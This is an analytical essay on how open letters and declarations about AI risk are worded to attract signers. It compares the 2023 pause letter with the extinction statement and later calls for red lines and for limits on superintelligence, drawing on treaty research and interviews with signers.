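An open letter is close to the single-policy case, since everyone signs the same text and nobody can soften a clause. Organisers could change that by letting people endorse clauses separately. In the invented example, each of six optional clauses would have 800 supporters, and the 262 people who accept all six could endorse them all. But the organisers would lose the simplicity of one text with one list of names, which is much of an open letter's appeal.

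Company pledges and government declarations leave more room for signers to take on different duties. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own danger thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration is flexible because phrases like "as appropriate" leave each government's duties open. Gilligan's treaty is also flexible, but it gives each state a limit that others can hold it to.

Writing a specific duty for each signer takes more work than writing one vague duty for all. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single multilateral agreement offers every state the same terms regardless of each state's costs, while tailored bilateral agreements avoid this but require more negotiations.

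How much members differ probably matters too. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off arises when a large group of states signs its first trade agreement, because their preferences vary widely. They expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements.

### What environmental treaties show

The largest test among these studies is the analysis of environmental treaties by Bernauer and colleagues. Besides the 30% drop in ratifications for specific numerical targets, they found several features that went with more ratifications:

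- Procedures for settling disputes: 29% more.
- Technical or financial help for any member: 79% more.
- Technical or financial help reserved for developing countries: 648% more, or about seven and a half times as many.

These results suggest that clauses can attract signers. By the researchers' estimates, a treaty with both numerical targets and help for developing countries would have about five times as many ratifications as a similar treaty with neither. The Montreal Protocol has both, along with monitoring and enforcement, and 164 countries had ratified it by 2006. The Kyoto Protocol has similar features but had 109 ratifications. The UN climate convention it builds on sets no numerical targets and had 170.

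The figure for developing countries probably overstates the causal effect. Negotiators who want nearly every country to join a treaty have a reason to include such help, so that goal may explain both the clause and the ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

They also think they probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries. Negotiators may have dropped the least popular targets before finishing the text, and the sample contains no treaties that failed at that stage. The same problem affects any comparison of published declarations on AI risk. A clause that would have driven everyone away is unlikely to appear in the final text, so the clauses that do appear will seem to deter fewer signers than proposed clauses in general would.

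Specific targets can also be undemanding. The Montreal Protocol is an example, if Downs and colleagues are right that countries had already made most of the cuts. Bernauer and colleagues coded the text of treaties. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, calls depth in the text *de jure* and depth in members' behavior *de facto*. The effect on ratifications might well be larger for targets that would force a country to change its behavior.

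The treaty results are at best suggestive for open letters, because ratification usually involves a legislature, whereas an individual can sign a letter in a minute. Letters also offer signers no money, while a government declaration can promise benefits. The New Delhi declaration, for example, which had the most endorsers of any summit text, was largely about spreading access to AI.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing why

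Reasons count as clauses too, and they may be the easiest to remove. Suppose the invented letter with six clauses consists of three demands and three reasons for them. Deleting the reasons raises the number of signers from 262 to 512 without weakening any demand.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes agreements of this kind among judges and lawyers, who often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular, whereas the usual advice to drafters is to become more general when people disagree.

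General wording can also work. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which helps people write a constitution, from agreement on particular practices, which helps them live under one. *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, in Angelus News, repeats a story the philosopher Jacques Maritain told about the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When someone expressed surprise that supporters of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the supporters replied that they agreed "provided we are not asked why".

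The superintelligence statement calls for a particular action, a prohibition, and its signers range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, who are unlikely to share a political theory that supports it. The extinction statement is more abstract, so its signers endorsed a priority but could still disagree about every policy that might follow from it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy before any of these texts existed. They were concerned about a split between researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies that both wanted for their own reasons, including rules against AI-generated disinformation and limits on military AI. They recommended this only where the underlying disagreement seemed impossible to settle soon and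 the practical problem was urgent.

The proposal applies fairly well to open letters, since it was about experts and campaigners from the start. Sunstein's original setting differs in that a court has to decide the case in front of it, so judges are under pressure to find a result they can share. Nobody has to sign a letter, and people who dislike the compromise can stay away or write their own.

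Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far the signers agree. For example, signers could support the same pause in AI development but disagree about when to end it. Those worried about disinformation might want to resume development once developers could label AI-generated text, while those worried about extinction would want proof that the systems were controllable. Early agreement on one policy might also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer another.

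Stix and Maas warn most seriously against agreements that settle on a vague principle instead of a policy. They contrast "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names the required safety tests. People who sign the vague sentence have stopped arguing about their principles but still have no policy, which Stix and Maas call "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario". They recommend leaving out the reasons but keeping the action concrete.

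## The pause letter and the extinction statement

Neither of the two best-known AI letters of 2023 followed Stix and Maas's advice to leave out the reasons and keep the action concrete. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed a concrete action in its pause letter but also gave its reasons. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a reason for concern in its one-sentence extinction statement but proposed no action. The pause letter is dated 22 March, though Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day of the public signing. CAIS released its statement on 30 May.

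Many of the same people had to decide whether to sign each text that spring, so comparing them is about as close as this subject comes to an experiment on wording. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differ in aim as well as length, and some people's circumstances changed in between. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google so that he could speak more freely.

### The demand for a pause

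In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The pause had to be verifiable and "include all key actors"; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI itself said that not even the developers could understand or reliably control their systems, so it is hard to see how anyone could have met this standard in six months.

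Further requests follow. Labs should redirect their research towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Developers should also work with policymakers to create, at a minimum:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
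- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Together with the pause, the moratorium, the protocols and the change in research, that makes eleven requests in about 600 words.

FLI's reasons were just as varied. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, take over all jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now." It named human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous as precedents for holding back a technology.

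Readers soon asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring this by the total computation used in a training run, but didn't propose a number. The institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It believed that the leading companies wanted a pause but feared their competitors, so a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure to compete. It conceded that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

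### Who stayed out, and Altman's complaint

Prominent signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, one of them a co-founder of FLI, but few others from the leading labs did. Fortune reported that on launch day OpenAI, Microsoft and Google stayed silent and Anthropic made a non-committal comment. It also reported the objection that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that imposing one would be bad innovation policy.

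Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 13 April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. But Business Insider quotes him agreeing with parts of the letter's "thrust" and pointing out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it.

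The complaint was partly fair, because a lab planning a new model could not have worked out from the letter alone whether a system trained with less computation but better methods counted as more powerful. But Altman didn't offer a more exact version that he would sign, and better drafting probably would not have persuaded him to sign.

OpenAI's plans already resembled the request. On 16 May, Altman told the US Senate that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). On that schedule, OpenAI would not have started training a successor to GPT-4 until at least mid-November, nearly eight months after the letter's date. The delay itself would therefore have had little effect on OpenAI, unless it planned to train other powerful models. A public pledge would have been a greater burden,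 because it would have exposed the company to outside checks and stopped it from changing its plans. Google, meanwhile, continued developing its Gemini model.

### Interviews with early signers

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers why they had signed the pause letter. They wrote the paper for a course as computer science students at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a 26% response rate. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in a form. Respondents ranged from retired academics to company heads, and the interviewees lived on five continents.

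Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some thought a pause was the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, objected to both the request and the reasons for it. FLI displayed Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, among its most prominent signers, but he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

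Signatories of the pause letter had different reasons for signing. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Ricardo Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. Moshe Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

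Their worries about AI also differed from the letter's emphasis on losing control. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others talked about misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, the growing power of a few companies, or the poorly paid workers who label training data. The views they shared were much simpler than the letter's. Everyone who responded thought AI development was moving too fast, and no one wanted to leave it entirely to the market.

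Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias", and their percentages would be a poor guide to signatories' views even if they had published more of them. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. People with reservations may have had more reason to spend half an hour explaining their signature than people who agreed with every line, which would make disagreement look more common than it was. MIT is also overrepresented. But Vardi's case is enough to show that a leading expert can sign a text while rejecting most of it, and the sample includes several people with serious objections. These people were also among the early experts whose names gave the letter its credibility.

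### How the extinction statement reached the company heads

CAIS first showed its sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the main AI labs, where some employees signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private.

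Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push for a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". The sentence had to suit experts who worried about AI in general but disagreed about the specific dangers and how to address them. He also told Fortune that people might "object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He hoped that policy ideas would come later.

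The two lists of signers overlap less than one might expect from texts about the same technology:

| Person | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of Mila | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter | Yes | No |
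| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Yes | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher who had just left Google | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | No | No |

Gates had said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. The sentence from CAIS did not ask for a pause, so his objection did not apply. LeCun rejected the concern itself, so changing the request would not have persuaded him to sign. It is harder to explain why Musk and Wozniak did not sign the CAIS sentence, since someone willing to halt AI training would presumably also accept that its dangers deserve priority. Perhaps they disliked the weaker text, or nobody asked them in time.

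### Common knowledge and why a short sentence is enough

CAIS aimed to create common knowledge, which is a demanding standard. In the strict sense, people must know a fact, know that the others know it, know that the others know that they know it, and so on without end.

Suppose Anna and Ben work in the same laboratory, and both privately fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each would speak up at a staff meeting, but only if sure that the other would too. At first, each thinks they are alone in this fear, so both stay quiet. A colleague then tells Anna in private about Ben's fear. Anna knows that Ben still thinks he is alone, so she expects him to stay quiet and does the same.

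The colleague then tells Ben about Anna, again in private. Each now knows about the other's fear, but Anna doesn't know that Ben has heard about hers, so she still expects him to stay silent. Finally, both sign a notice on the laboratory door, and each sees the other reading it. Anna now knows that Ben knows about her fear, Ben knows that she knows this, and so on, which lets each count on the other to speak.

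Hendrycks thought the AI field was in much the same position as the two colleagues before the notice. He told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many people admitted their concerns in private. More private conversations would have corrected this belief only slowly, because nobody could have seen how many others were having them.

The notice on the door only needs to let Anna and Ben learn of each other's fear, so any sentence that both would honestly sign is enough. It doesn't need to contain a plan, and adding a demand for a six-month pause could defeat its purpose. If Ben feared a catastrophe but opposed the pause, he would not sign, and Anna would go on thinking that he was unconcerned.

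Brevity also helps people who did not sign. TIME and other outlets could print the entire statement in one line of a report, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. Anyone who followed the news therefore knew what the signers had endorsed and could assume that other readers had seen the same words, whereas few people who heard about the pause letter can have known all eleven of its requests.

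A public list works only if readers trust the names on it. The false names on the pause letter included LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a Vice report cited in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Center for AI Safety says it confirmed the signers of its extinction statement by email or personal contact.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could each know that the other two feared extinction and still expect them to keep training AI models. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust one another to stop. The one-sentence extinction statement was enough to reveal a shared fear, but a pause would require common knowledge of a commitment, which needs a stated action and some way to check that the others are carrying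 it out. FLI asked for both in its pause letter.

### What a signature asserts

People tend to read a signature as agreement with the whole text, and the clause argument in the previous section relied on a similar assumption. On that assumption, if each of FLI's eleven requests had 80% support and objections were independent, as in the invented example there, about 86 of every 1,000 experts would have signed, and Vardi and Baeza-Yates would not have been among them.

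Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." He said he weighs it up and asks whether the sentiment matches his own on average. VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed, disagreed with parts of the letter but "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good".

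Signing a long letter means roughly that the signer would rather have their name on it than off it. That judgement depends on the letter's likely effect and on who else has signed, as well as on the wording. An outsider can reasonably infer from Vardi's signature that he was worried about AI and wanted governments to do more, but not that he wanted a six-month pause or accepted any other particular request. FLI's 31,810 signatures are therefore evidence of widespread concern about the speed of AI development, but much weaker evidence of support for the pause.

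The 22-word extinction statement leaves less room for this, but still some. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and, two days after its release, published what amounts to a retraction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought were, like AI, risks to take seriously but not to panic about. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have focused on that word, and concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

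Schneier's mistake is understandable given the sentence's grammar. The sentence takes "the risk of extinction from AI" for granted instead of stating outright that AI could kill everyone. Its claim is about the priority of that risk, so a hurried reader can agree with the claim and miss what it presupposes.

Vardi and Schneier both signed texts they did not fully believe. Vardi knew he disagreed when he signed. Schneier thought he agreed, and once he noticed the problem, he could name the word responsible and say he had been wrong. Signers of a long text can later say they never agreed with a particular part, but signers of a short one who deny believing it have to explain themselves, as Schneier did.

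Even careful signers of the extinction statement committed to very little, because its one sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen. Schneier quotes three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a major scientific advance. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand over the next century and someone who expected disaster within ten years could both sign it. It can therefore be common knowledge that hundreds of experts take the risk of extinction seriously, even if they disagree widely about how serious it is.

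### Attention to present harms

FLI cited research to support its first claim, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The research included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, publicly objected. Gebru pointed out that they had warned against claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. She said FLI had cited them for "the opposite of what we say".

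Their joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, blames present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's requests, including watermarking, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. Axbom (2023) quotes them as "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed the letter. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, said the letter distracted from rules and enforcement "we need in the here and now". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

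FLI replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and job losses, and had supported laws and standards that address them. The letter does contain several measures against present harms. The interviews support FLI's defense better than its reply does, because they show that some signers shared many of the critics' concerns and saw the letter as a way to draw attention to present harms.

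Readers may not have received the message the signers intended. The New York Times and BBC headlines listed in Schneier's post are both about extinction, and CAIS had given journalists little else to report. Bender repeated her objection when the extinction statement appeared, tweeting that people should worry about the real harms done by corporations and "not abt Skynet", the killer computer in the *Terminator* films.

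Hendrycks answered on Twitter, in remarks quoted by TIME. He listed bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weapons among the risks that need attention and argued that societies can manage several at once, writing that "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to consider only them. In its newsletter a week later, the Center for AI Safety backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, one to make developers legally liable for harm from their systems and one to let humans override an AI system's decisions.

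Hendrycks is right that a government can regulate biased hiring software and dangerous frontier models at the same time, and liability could help with both. But his critics' claim was about attention, which is scarcer than the power to pass laws. A minister who spends a month preparing for one kind of risk has a month less for others. Neither side offered the evidence needed to settle the matter, a comparison of news coverage and legislation before and after the two texts. The best part of the CAIS reply is its support for AI Now's proposals, but it appeared in a newsletter that far fewer people will have read than the statement.

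### The cost of signing

Meyer objected that the extinction statement let company heads advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. He thought its lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei. He also noticed that Altman had criticised the pause letter for having too little nuance before signing this one-sentence statement, which had even less.

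The extinction statement imposed no duties on its signatories, but Altman had made more specific proposals in the weeks before it. He told the Senate that AI needed government regulation, supported licences for developers of the largest models, and joined two OpenAI colleagues in proposing an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. These proposals make it less likely that he signed the vague text to avoid discussing rules. They don't prove that he would have welcomed any particular rule, and TIME notes that he had resisted parts of the European Union's plans.

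Most signers of the pause letter also gave up nothing by signing, since they were asking others to stop. Company heads were the ones who would have had to give something up if they signed a specific demand, and CAIS got their signatures by leaving such demands out of the extinction statement.

The developers who signed could not later dismiss the danger without contradicting themselves. That October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that when so many of the biggest developers themselves warn of these risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He could not have made that argument if only professors had signed. The signatures therefore had some effect, but they put more pressure on governments than on the companies.

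### What followed

No pause followed the letter in 2023. Reiner thought companies might have slowed down a little but admitted that it was impossible to know. OpenAI's delay in starting GPT-5 is poor evidence that the letter had an effect, since Altman never attributed the delay to it.

Other organisations acted within days. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI, and FLI says it used the letter to urge them to do so. According to Reuters, civil society groups in the United States and the EU also pressed lawmakers to restrain OpenAI.

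It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the letter, and his group filed its complaint the same week, so it had probably been working on the complaint already. FLI claimed only to have "added to momentum".

Official reactions to the extinction statement are easier to trace, because politicians quoted it. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the experts' warning in her annual address and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate science panel (ANSA, 2023). Sunak read out the whole statement in his October speech, a week before the Bletchley summit. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international expert panel.

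CAIS also pointed to a change at the White House. The press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction, but a few months later the government's new research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. The White House published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

Sunak's speech is the best-documented case, but it is mixed. He told people not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government had already put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, so he was moving in this direction anyway. The sentence gave him a reason for concern but left the response to him, and he chose testing and research over binding rules. The institute's remit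 covered bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks, which partly supports Hendrycks's "yes/and".

AI companies faced the question of slowing down again in August 2026. OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Altman explained OpenAI's decision as what the company had "always said" it would do if capabilities outpaced safety work.

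## How later statements were worded to gain signers

By the end of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had ignored a letter demanding a pause but had signed a one-sentence statement that made no demands. Three later groups of organisers wanted to ask for something and still attract signers whom the pause letter had missed. They produced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025), the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) and *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). All three involve *narrowing*, which means removing, postponing or softening content so that more people will sign.

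### Four ways to narrow a demand

Suppose a campaigner starts with the demand "Governments must stop companies from building AI that improves itself" and expects many people to refuse to sign it. The table shows four ways to reword it.

| Way of narrowing | Rewritten demand | Who might now sign | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing content | "By next year, governments must agree which kinds of AI no company may build." | People who want limits but would draw them elsewhere | Where the limits lie |
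| Attaching conditions | "Governments must stop companies from building AI that improves itself until scientists agree it is safe." | People who oppose a permanent ban | Who decides whether scientists agree |
| Asking for an option | "Governments must prepare the means to stop companies from building AI that improves itself." | People who think it is too early to stop | Whether anyone will use the means |
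| Choosing a softer word | "Governments must manage how companies build AI that improves itself." | People who dislike the word "stop" | Whether managing can include stopping |

Postponing content makes a text less specific. Adding a condition makes it more specific but less stringent, because the added detail limits the demand. An option can be very specific, with a budget and a delivery date, and still change nothing until someone uses it. Softer wording usually makes a text somewhat less specific and less stringent.

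### Red lines without the lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but it doesn't specify what the red lines should be. Candidates appear only in the FAQ, and include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human. The organisers leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Even so, the launch press release describes an agreement to prohibit "specific AI uses and behaviors".

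The signers include eleven former heads of state and ministers, and fifteen winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Some senior company staff also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), was one of the call's two lead organisers. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his series of posts on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that including a specific line "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was also unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the wordings they considered would have done more harm than good. Even without the lines, the call took until seven months after the Paris summit of February 2025 to come out. Segerie recalls that some colleagues had expected to finish within ten days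 of the summit.

Doubt about the wording is a good reason to wait, since a badly worded red line in a famous text could be hard to remove. The fear of losing signers is harder to reconcile with the organisers' FAQ, which describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. According to the FAQ, the United States and China have already agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions away from AI, and all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Given these agreements, it is hard to see which signers a red line on nuclear launch decisions would have driven away. Perhaps the organisers expected that naming one line would start an argument about all the others.

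Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was glad on the whole that the campaign existed. But he replied to Segerie that of course everyone would like some clear line on AI, and "the central question is what the lines should be!" A red line usually means a recognisable point that triggers drastic action once someone crosses it, and Habryka found no such points in the examples. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the Security Council that September that AI must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. Habryka thought current systems already helped slightly with biological weapons, so he asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie answered that the campaign had never advocated Guterres's line and that some red lines are indeed useless.

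Habryka then invented three red lines in the same form as the examples in the FAQ, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population. He considered all three terrible policies. A person could therefore support "red lines" and oppose most of the rules that might result. He predicted later confusion and conflict, because signers had pictured very different things.

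In reply, Segerie argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. In his example, the aviation and nuclear industries work with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and adding or removing a zero would matter little. This is a reasonable defence of arbitrary thresholds, but the call has no thresholds. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a later essay, describes what can happen before any are set. A company deploys a system with a dangerous capability, and people start arguing about whether it has crossed a line only after the deployment.

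The organisers went on to work on the content of the lines. Segerie told Habryka that he had run a workshop on concrete lines that same day. The Future Society, which co-led the call, held discussions without attribution among groups of experts. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) suggests using evidence from AI incidents to identify, refine and enforce the lines.

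A year after the launch, both organisations joined the group AI Safety Connect in a statement only about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit this process. The IDAIS scientists had already proposed a red line on self-improvement at their Beijing meeting in March 2024.

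### Where the end-of-2026 deadline stands

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines for AI, though they were discussing AI far more than before. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that September's UN General Assembly, up from five in 2022. The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At that meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An enforceable global agreement would be very hard to reach without the United States.

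Smaller groups of countries went further. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA, Segerie's own organisation, complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His deadline is almost a year later than the one in the red lines call.

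Governments have already tried to negotiate one of the lines in the FAQ, but they couldn't agree on firm rules. In September 2025, Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons without human control. The Geneva talks on such weapons ended in November 2026 with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

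This supports both Segerie's view that specific lines divide people and Habryka's view that choosing the lines is the main task. The organisers spared their signers a dispute by leaving the lines out, but governments still have to settle it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably.

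FLI had earlier demanded a pause limited mainly by time, with a six-month term that did not depend on whether anyone had learned to control AI. The conditions for ending the later ban depend on results, so it could last two years or a century.

The conditions for lifting the ban allow people who want opposite futures to sign the same statement. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure diseases can support a ban that ends once the technology is safe, while someone who never wants superintelligence can sign because they expect that scientists or the public will never be satisfied. This may help explain why people as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice were among the more than 134,000 signatories. The conditions could also deter some people, such as those who think a ban this hard to lift would outlast its justification.

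The statement's main terms are open to dispute. It is unclear whether there would be a broad consensus if 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and the other 30% expected a disaster. FLI also doesn't specify which public must give its support, or who would measure that support. The word "superintelligence" also makes the ban harder to enforce. Segerie calls the concept "very blurry" and thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will reach it gradually, without passing any obvious threshold. A company could then break the ban without knowing it, and a regulator could discover this too late.

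A workable prohibition would therefore have to apply earlier, to something that inspectors can measure. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Many people who signed a call to ban superintelligence probably did not have in mind a limit that would have ruled out a chatbot from 2023.

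A different approach is to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Segerie points to OpenAI's safety framework, under which self-improvement is "critical" if, for several months, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Signers of FLI's statement could reasonably prefer either method, or reject both, without contradicting it.

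### An option to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down in case the world later needs them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The table lists the parts of the request in order.

| Wording | What the signers request | What stays open |
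|---|---|---|
| "Building on work already underway" | More than the existing monitoring of new models | Whether that monitoring is any good |
| "the U.S. government" | Action by one named government | What their own employers should do |
| "support" | Some form of backing | Whether this means money, laws, diplomacy or only words |
| "an international effort" | Participation by more than one country | Which countries, including whether China takes part |
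| "develop the technical and governance tools" | Ways to carry out and check a slowdown | By when, and who could decide to use them |
| "deliberately pace" | Control over the speed of progress | Whether that includes a complete stop |
| "the frontier of automated AI development" | A focus on the most advanced AI that does AI research | Where the frontier begins |

The request is for tools that might be used later, so people can sign without deciding whether AI is already moving too fast. It also uses a softer word, "pace", which can cover anything from a slight delay to a halt, whereas the "pause" FLI called for in 2023 meant a halt.

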